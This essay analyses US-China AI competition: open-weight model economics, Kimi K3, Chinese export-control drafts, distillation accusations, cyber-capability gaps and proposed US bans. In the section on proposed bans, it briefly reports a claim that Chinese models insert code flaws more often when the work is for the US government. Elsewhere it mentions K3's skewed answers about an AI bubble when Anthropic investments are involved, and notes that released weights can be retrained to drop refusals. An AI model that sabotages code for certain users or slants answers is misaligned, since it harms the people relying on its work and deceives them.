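1,880,000 million tokens × $0.27 per million ≈ $510,000

A full year at that rate would bring in about $26 million, roughly a quarter of Moonshot's revenue at the time. This is an upper estimate of Moonshot's income from the platform, because it assumes Moonshot handled every request itself at full price.

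Other Chinese laboratories have the same problem. Open-weight models accounted for most of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, but only a little over a quarter of the roughly $4.6 million that customers spent each day. All their developers and hosts shared that portion, around $1.2 million a day. A year earlier, according to Yicai Global, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model among the platform's nine most used. Chinese developers have therefore gained a great deal of traffic quickly but earned much less money from it.

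OpenRouter's data leaves out Chinese companies' subscriptions, their own APIs and most of their business in China, so they may be doing better than these figures suggest. But in December 2025, Stanford HAI judged it uncertain whether their ways of making money from open models would last.

### A higher price and a tighter licence

With K3, Moonshot raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for its Sonnet models. Part of the increase must reflect the cost of running a larger model. Moonshot also has little reason to keep its prices low when it has to turn away subscribers.

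The licence change may matter more than the price. Most hosts of K2.6 charge less than Moonshot does, but large hosts of K3 need separate agreements with the company. If those agreements give Moonshot a share of the hosts' sales, it can earn money when K3 runs on other companies' chips while still letting people download the model.

This arrangement could keep Chinese models open for longer by removing one of the main commercial reasons to close them. It would also weaken Demarais's argument about price. A ministry in a poor country could still download K3, but renting it from a host might cost as much for the same output as using an American model.

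### The government's part

Chinese officials were promoting open technology well before K2.6. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness", which President Xi used in July 2026, to the national AI plan of 2017, before anyone was building large language models. In *Open models and practical propagation*, an essay for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, Borràs (2025) describes the government's more recent "AI+" plan to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and public administration. Free models that companies can adapt help with that. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes more direct state support for developers, through a huge public project to build computing power and a "whole-of-nation" approach to developing large general-purpose models.

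Some Chinese scholars do describe open models as a grand strategy. Borràs cites Di Dongshen, who compares their spread to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, with China expanding in the Global South before it conquers Western markets. Another analyst, Liu Shaoshan, thinks Beijing could lead in setting standards if the world adopts Chinese models before American ones. These scholars are interpreting a trend, and their comments are not evidence that officials told Moonshot or Alibaba to publish anything.

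Borràs writes that the open models came from competing private companies, whereas China's chip industry received large government subsidies. Local officials in cities such as Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, helped mainly by giving private companies room to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success" in early 2025, which would be unlikely if they had planned it. The evidence suggests that the strategy began with the companies and that the government took it up later.

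The government can still influence companies without giving orders. Lawfare argues that Chinese companies' dependence on scarce resources gives them a reason to follow the government's priorities, and that tighter American export controls make them more dependent. A start-up that needs officials' help to find computing power has good reason to keep them happy. The chip shortage may therefore encourage open releases and also make companies quicker to stop them if Beijing objects. Stanford HAI concludes that government support was a substantial but not the only cause of open models' success, and warns that this support may not continue.

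### Companies that already hold models back

Alibaba has kept its latest Qwen models closed, although Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai offer both closed and open-weight models, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Google and OpenAI similarly publish some open-weight models but reserve their most capable ones for paid services.

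Alibaba has more to gain from withholding its best models than Moonshot does. It has a large cloud business, so a customer who runs a free copy of Qwen on someone else's servers may be a lost sale. Moonshot ran out of capacity in three days and needed other companies' servers. If that is the main difference between them, Moonshot may also start to withhold its best models once it has enough chips to serve its customers.

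Competition limits how far Chinese companies can move away from open weights. Few people will pay for a closed Qwen unless it is clearly better than the newest Kimi or DeepSeek model they can download. Baidu's move from closed models towards open ones suggests that a closed strategy is hard to sustain when rivals give away good models.

### The talks with officials

In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its three anonymous sources said the talks covered unreleased models, and two said they included open models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence and of restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Any limits on access might apply only to future models.

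The talks were part of a broader effort to keep AI technology in China. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Chinese legal experts discussed open-source AI at a roundtable in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. They proposed that developers of basic tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay private or be available only within China. It would be hard to keep a publicly downloadable model within China, since one person with a copy could send it abroad.

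Less than two weeks after the Reuters report, Xi called for open source and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Webster warns against reading this as a promise that releases will continue. Xi also called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability" in the speech. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Trivium China, a research firm, similarly describes Beijing as weighing the competitiveness of its models against security risk and controllability.

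Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that China's most powerful models are "unlikely to remain freely downloadable" (Fedasiuk 2026, *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, published on 1 October). This forecast covers only the strongest models, so China could withhold those and continue to publish good ones.

### The October draft

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Officials justified the controls partly by the risk of people using AI to attack critical systems, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). But the draft is less strict about open releases than the July reports suggested. The table is based on Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the commerce ministry's explanation.

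| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | No export licence needed |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
| Weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Near-automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
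| Restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence needed |
| Banned technology | No export allowed |

The banned technologies include AI that generates and alters malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find security flaws in software. A good general coding model can do some of both, so much depends on how officials classify it. The ministry says in its published answers to reporters that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that it consulted the main companies beforehand. Moonshot could still publish a future Kimi almost at once if it counted as restricted, but could not publish it at all if officials decided that it contained banned technology.

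MOFCOM's notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires companies to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. These questions suit a sale to one foreign buyer better than a public download. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That means the process took them at most six days.

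The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but "is making clear that it can". That seems right, because companies would need a ministry's licence to release weights to the public. The licence is automatic and would barely slow them down, but officials could later make it harder to get. The draft also gives companies a small extra reason to keep models closed, because selling access through an API requires no licence.

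### Why a release is hard to undo

The safety argument for withholding weights is that nobody can take them back once they are released. A company that runs a closed model can look for misuse, block a customer, correct a flaw or withdraw the model. When the American export controls on Fable and Mythos came in June, Anthropic could disable both models for every user. If Moonshot deleted its own copy of K2.6, the copies on other companies' servers would keep working.

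Safeguards don't solve this problem, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as the House committees' example of Zhipu's model shows.

The danger of a release depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. Now that K3 is public, withholding a model that is no more capable would protect hardly anyone. This may be why officials were considering limits only on future models.

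Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will cause Beijing to stop releases. Dissidents would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms with identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop them. If the six-to-seven-month gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models in cybersecurity holds, people will be able to download a model as capable in that area as the best closed models of June 2026 by around the start of 2027.

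This concern is hard to separate from the wish for an advantage. Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, partly because Washington might use it against China. Withholding Chinese weights would not prevent that, but it would keep criminals and other governments from downloading a Chinese equivalent. The draft exempts APIs, so foreigners could still use a restricted model online. The developer could monitor those users and cut them off, which it can't do with people who have downloaded the weights. The exemption suggests that Beijing cares more about control than about keeping its best models from foreigners.

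### Releases since July

The talks have not stopped the releases so far. Moonshot published K3's weights 19 days after Reuters reported on the meetings. Z.ai, which took part in the meetings, had made GLM-5.3 available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On 4 November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still the best open-weight model a month later by Raschka's measure.

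Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to let companies keep releasing weights. Chatham House argues that limiting downloads would make Chinese models less appealing and could reduce their global popularity, which China partly relies on in its attempt to shape international AI rules.

These releases are good evidence that the government had not decided by early November to withhold every leading model. They are a weaker test of Fedasiuk's forecast, because two months is a short time and companies may have stronger models they haven't announced. The forecast would be much more plausible if Moonshot or DeepSeek followed Alibaba in selling access to a model clearly more capable than any it let people download. An earlier sign would be longer delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights, which took ten days for K3.

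## Whether the most capable models still decide the race

Demarais thinks Western leaders focus too much on chips and the most powerful American models, but Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, wants them to focus on these more. In late July 2026, McGuire told the council's president, Michael Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the United States should widen its lead by forcing Chinese companies to develop AI with Chinese technology alone. If McGuire is right, China could supply most of the world's cheap models and still lose the more important contest to build the most capable ones.

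### Revenue and the pace of research

Customers spend nearly three quarters of their money on closed models even on OpenRouter, where open-weight models process most of the tokens. That money helps pay for the next generation of models. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power in 2026, according to *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS calls this spending a bet that the resulting advances will earn enough to fund the next breakthrough.

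The bet could fail if customers need the best models only rarely. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave the other 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose all queries were the same length and closed models cost eight times as much per token, as they did on OpenRouter in November. Closed models would then receive:

(5 × 8) ÷ (5 × 8 + 95 × 1) = 0.30, or 30 percent of the money

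To keep three quarters of it, closed models would have to cost 57 times as much as open ones. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, so a ratio of 57 isn't absurd, but customers would have to pay that much more for everything they sent to a closed model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) also suggests that the American bet may be losing ground to cheaper open models.

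The better argument that the most capable models still decide the race is that they help build their successors. According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A speed-up like that would take a while to appear in the usual measure of the capability gap. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one, and only the American company doubles its pace. The Chinese company would still be six months behind for the next six months, because it would be reaching levels that its rival had passed at the old pace. By the end of that period, the difference in capability would have doubled. The Chinese company would be nine months behind after a year and fifteen months behind after two years.

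In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin doubts that any such lead would last. He argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and he points out that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. This is a good reply to people who expect the first company with human-level AI to win permanently, but it is less convincing if the lead grows for a few years, because a lot can happen in that time.

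The example also assumes that the Chinese company can't speed up its own research. Whether it can depends partly on chips, because AI agents that run experiments need computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders say a shortage of computing power puts China roughly two years behind the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation. If AI does more of the research, this shortage could hurt Chinese laboratories more than it has so far.

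China might also lead by collecting data from AI at work in factories, robots and research, a strategy Luong describes. Specialised real-world data is valuable in these areas, and an American laboratory with the best coding model wouldn't automatically have it.

### Cyberattacks and defence

A lead of a few months is most obviously useful in security. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. McGuire points out that CIA director John Ratcliffe likened AI to "digital nuclear weapons" in June.

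Chinese models were well behind in cyberattack ability in the summer. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

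Even a temporary lead gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. That lead lasted about five months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model deemed too dangerous for general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China Select Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks on its own at a comparable level. The committees conclude that America can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But five months is only slightly less than six, and Epoch AI estimated the lead over GLM-5.3, Z.ai's leading open-weight model in October, at six to seven months.

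The committees also describe an attack that apparently needed no frontier model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Governments that watch only the most capable models could miss attacks like this one. Demarais's essay is about influence, but its advice to pay attention to widely available models therefore also makes sense for security.

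Graylin questions whether armed forces can use a short lead. The American military can take more than 12 months to accredit a model for national security work. Graylin cites reports that the military planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If so, the military was using a model much further behind the frontier than Chinese laboratories are. But this delay is as much a reason to speed up accreditation as to care less about the frontier. The argument also hardly applies to hackers, who don't need accreditation to use a new model.

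Graylin adds that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such comparisons miss what made Mythos different. Other models can perform many of the same steps, but Mythos could combine them and carry out attacks by itself on a large scale. On that view, two models with similar scores on short tests can pose very different dangers.

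### What Kimi K3 showed

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Mowshowitz estimates that K3 has about 50 billion active parameters, compared with K2.6's 32 billion. K3 can process a million tokens at once, about four times as many as K2.6.

Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building web pages and other user interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* took this and other results from the testing site Arena as proof that America's lead was gone. But Moonshot conceded in its own announcement that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

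| Test | Result for Kimi K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Axios |
| Arena, text | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 | Axios |
| Legal work (Harvey) | First on tasks with every criterion met | Mowshowitz |
| Debate | Second to Fable 5 | Mowshowitz |
| Epoch AI's overall index (preliminary, unofficial) | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Mowshowitz |
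| UK–US cyber assessment | 32.2%, against 76.2% for top US models | Shen |

Mowshowitz calls K3 a very good model but warns against overrating it. He puts it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Its score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models. Some of its gain came from its size, and Moonshot can't easily triple the size of its models again soon.

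Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at the highest effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol. Mowshowitz also thinks that developers can train models on the kinds of short, well-defined tasks in benchmarks without training on the tests themselves. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its pretraining, the stage before a model is taught to follow instructions and reason, was about eight months behind.

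Scoring rules can exaggerate a lead too. K3 came first by a wide margin on the legal benchmark when a task counted only if the model met every criterion. But K3 met 94.6 percent of the individual criteria, and the runner-up met 93.6 percent. If each task had 20 independent criteria, K3 would meet all of them on 33 percent of tasks (0.946²⁰) and the runner-up on 27 percent, so a gap of one percentage point would become six.

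Some users preferred K3 to Fable for web design and 3D graphics. Others found K3 slow or said it finished only 70 to 90 percent of what they asked for. Mowshowitz wrote before the weights came out, when Moonshot's servers were so overloaded that many people couldn't try the model, and he said he was less certain than usual.

K3 doesn't fit Demarais's description of Chinese models very well. It was better than good enough on several tests, and it wasn't especially cheap. McGuire notes that its input price of $3 per million tokens was higher than that of some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships. On one word-puzzle benchmark, it cost more to run than Fable. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Graylin says that for 98 percent of customers, a small difference in quality isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. But by Axios's comparison, K3 cost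 only 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus cost about 1.7 times as much. Graylin's argument fits DeepSeek's small models much better than K3.

K3 also makes it harder to call the American lead safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 was probably close to six months behind, and Z.ai's model did better in September. Amodei's estimate wasn't clearly wrong, but anyone who had planned on a twelve-month lead had to reconsider.

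### Distillation

When a company distils a rival's model, it sends the model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model can then learn ways of reasoning that were expensive for the rival to develop. Companies also distil their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. American laboratories object to rivals distilling their models because their terms of use forbid customers to train competing models this way.

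In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

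Billions of tokens is a small amount. At Claude Opus 4.7's list price of $25 per million output tokens, ten billion would cost $250,000, and K2.6 processed nearly 190 times as many in the one week it ranked first on OpenRouter. The low price helps explain why the practice is attractive. The small volume helps explain why it is hard to stop, since a laboratory would have to spot the suspicious traffic among its ordinary business.

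American officials made more specific accusations about K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while avoiding detection. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of using its models in this way.

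There is good public evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on text from Claude. One user found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its reasoning followed Claude's patterns, for example by ending with decisions about formatting. Like Claude, K3 also gave a lower chance of an AI bubble bursting when the question involved an investment in Anthropic. These similarities don't show how Moonshot got the text, because people post a lot of Claude's writing online.

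Moonshot can't have copied all of K3 from Fable. Fable came out in June, less than seven weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training. It could have used answers from older Claude models for longer. The commentator Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15 percent of K3's unusually large gains on benchmarks, and that much of the rest came from training aimed at benchmarks and from shallow generalisation.

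Distillation might also explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. Fable refuses many requests in that field, so a model trained on its answers would have few good examples to learn from. Mowshowitz finds this idea interesting, but the user who proposed it thought a more likely explanation was that open-weight models are worse at reasoning.

Beijing called the accusations baseless and described the threats of sanctions and bans as "technological bullying", DW reports. Graylin argues that nearly all labs distil one another's models, including in the United States. McGuire says the leading American companies distil only their own models. Neither offers evidence about what happens inside the companies. Their disagreement matters because a sanction would look much less fair if American companies also distilled one another's models.

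Several analysts who want the United States to act still think Washington exaggerates how much distillation explains China's progress in AI. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that DeepSeek's big efficiency gain in early 2025 came mainly from a change in how it trained its model to reason, and that Moonshot developed its agent swarms itself. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese companies but not stop them. Chan thinks the small gap between K3 and the best American models is much harder to explain by distillation alone, and points to the talent and resources behind Chinese AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the strategy, so either they have information these analysts lack or they overstate its role.

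Even partial dependence weakens Demarais's distinction between two races. Cheap Chinese models would improve more slowly if American companies stopped producing better ones to learn from. Chinese laboratories also openly buy training data from American data-labelling firms, which reportedly earn about $500 million a year from these sales, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report. American companies depend on Chinese work too, since Anysphere built the main model in Cursor on Kimi K2.5 and anyone can study the methods that Chinese laboratories publish.

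This gives some support to both sides. A company that learns mainly from its rival's answers will struggle to overtake it, which favours McGuire. But it can supply most of the world's routine work without overtaking anyone. American companies could pay for the expensive research while Chinese companies used some of the results to win customers. CNAS fears this outcome, which would leave the United States ahead at the frontier but with less and less money to stay there.

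### Chips as the remaining lever

McGuire doubts that the United States can fully prevent distillation, and would concentrate on the parts of training that a company can't copy, which take enormous computing power. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire adds that the companies hosting K3 run it almost entirely on American chips, so China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its place.

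If the White House is right, K3 weakens Demarais's claim that Chinese companies don't need the latest chips to win. In that case, the best Chinese model of the summer needed American chips for its training. Moonshot then had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. The export controls would also look only partly successful, because Moonshot got the chips despite them. Chan's account of K3 implies that China can train models this large on its own hardware, which would weaken McGuire's argument, but Chan doesn't say what hardware Moonshot used.

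Graylin thinks the export controls have failed. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. Most other estimates from 2026 are higher, and the gap might have shrunk even further without the controls. Graylin has a stronger argument that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips, which would reduce American influence later even if the controls work now.

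McGuire also wants a larger lead for safety reasons. If China is close behind, he argues, an American president may feel unable to regulate AI for fear of losing the lead, and Chinese companies may cut corners because they think they can catch up. Graylin answers that China already regulates its AI industry heavily and that sensible rules wouldn't slow American companies down. McGuire predicted that the American lead would be larger by the summer of 2027. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lead in early December doesn't yet suggest that the lead is growing.

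### Proposals to ban Chinese models

President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models after K3's launch, and Bessent threatened sanctions over theft. According to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared harming innovation stopped both plans.

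McGuire proposes a ban with three parts:

- American businesses could not deal with Chinese AI companies through those companies' own APIs.
- American cloud companies could not host Chinese models for their customers.
- Nobody anywhere could use American AI chips to run Chinese models.

It would cover both open and closed Chinese models, but people who downloaded one for personal use would not go to jail. McGuire's main worry is that AI is starting to write most of the world's code. He says there is evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert flaws when the context indicates that the work is for the American government. A company could try to train this behavior out of a model, but could not confirm from the weights that it had succeeded.

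The last part of the ban would matter most outside the United States. A host in Nairobi or Singapore with NVIDIA chips would no longer be allowed to run Qwen or Kimi. That might stop Chinese models from becoming the default, but it would offer users no replacement and give governments a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips instead. Axios objects more mildly that restrictions could protect American companies at home while giving up users abroad.

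Twenty-five American companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs these models, so it gains from their popularity.

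Some options are narrower than a general ban. Fedasiuk would sanction companies that use large-scale fraud to extract American models, but leave distillation itself legal because a ban on it would be unenforceable. Ball predicted that agencies would issue enough warnings about Chinese models to deter banks and other regulated companies from using them. Mowshowitz opposes a general ban but would consider keeping the models out of critical infrastructure. According to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot, some government departments had banned their staff from using the models by July, while private companies remained free to use them.

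### The House chairmen's report

The two House committees began their investigation in April, amid what the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) calls growing concern over unauthorised distillation. By November their question had become close to Demarais's. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined whether American strategy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

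The report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. Smalley lists the main ones:

- start an American initiative for open-weight AI;
- set a standard for recording where models come from;
- require a list of the AI components in a product, like a list of ingredients;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

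Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would extend to federal systems and allow a few exceptions. The chairmen therefore asked for much less than McGuire did. A company like Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support, as long as it wasn't doing federal work.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that the report matters because it shows the risk of America not competing seriously in cheap open models. He doubts warnings will help much because he thinks companies will always ignore security to save money. If he is right, the most important of the report's 12 recommendations is to build an American alternative. But the report has only about one page on that, and about five on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

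Other politicians have taken up the idea. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). These efforts are mainly about American companies and security. Demarais asked what the West could offer a ministry or a start-up in the Global South, and a list of the AI components in American software does not help either of them.

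### American open-weight models

American companies have done more than Congress to respond to the essay. In July Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, an open-weight model designed for customers to adapt extensively. A developer working in Luganda or Hausa needs a model like that, provided it already has some ability in the language. NVIDIA is expanding its Nemotron family, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December by Raschka's measure. Meta's Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal device, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), so it could suit users who can't rent a data-centre server.

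American open-weight models still trail Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

But Demarais's argument makes this less of a problem. K2.6 was at least five months behind the best closed models when the essay called Chinese models good enough for most purposes. In early December Ergo was about as far behind, and the best closed models had become much better by then. If K2.6 was good enough in May, Ergo should be too, at least for the same kinds of work. An American alternative needs to be easy to get, cheap to run and useful in local languages, even if it doesn't beat Kimi. There is much less evidence about whether Ergo, Inkling or Nemotron meets those conditions. Their prices will depend on how many companies host them and how much computing power they need.

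NVIDIA has the clearest reason to keep releasing open models, because it expects customisable models to increase demand for its chips and software. It can afford to give away Nemotron as long as people run it on NVIDIA hardware. A start-up such as Thinking Machines has to find income elsewhere, as Moonshot does.

Some analysts want governments to support open-weight models. Jason Hsu thinks that America and its allies should build them on a large scale instead of answering Chinese limits on exports with a ban. In a study published by the RAND Corporation, Daniels and Dohmen recommend stronger support for open models in the United States, changes to export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. Hedlin wants safer open-weight models to be a national priority. Making them safer will be difficult, because anyone who downloads an American model can remove its safeguards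 as easily as those of a Chinese one.

Ball says that when he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models cheaply and then give them away. He fears this would turn AI into a state-run public service. He also argues that free models discourage investment in the most capable models by reducing what companies can earn from them. If he is right, an American open-weight model good enough to replace Kimi abroad would also take some business from OpenAI and Anthropic at home.
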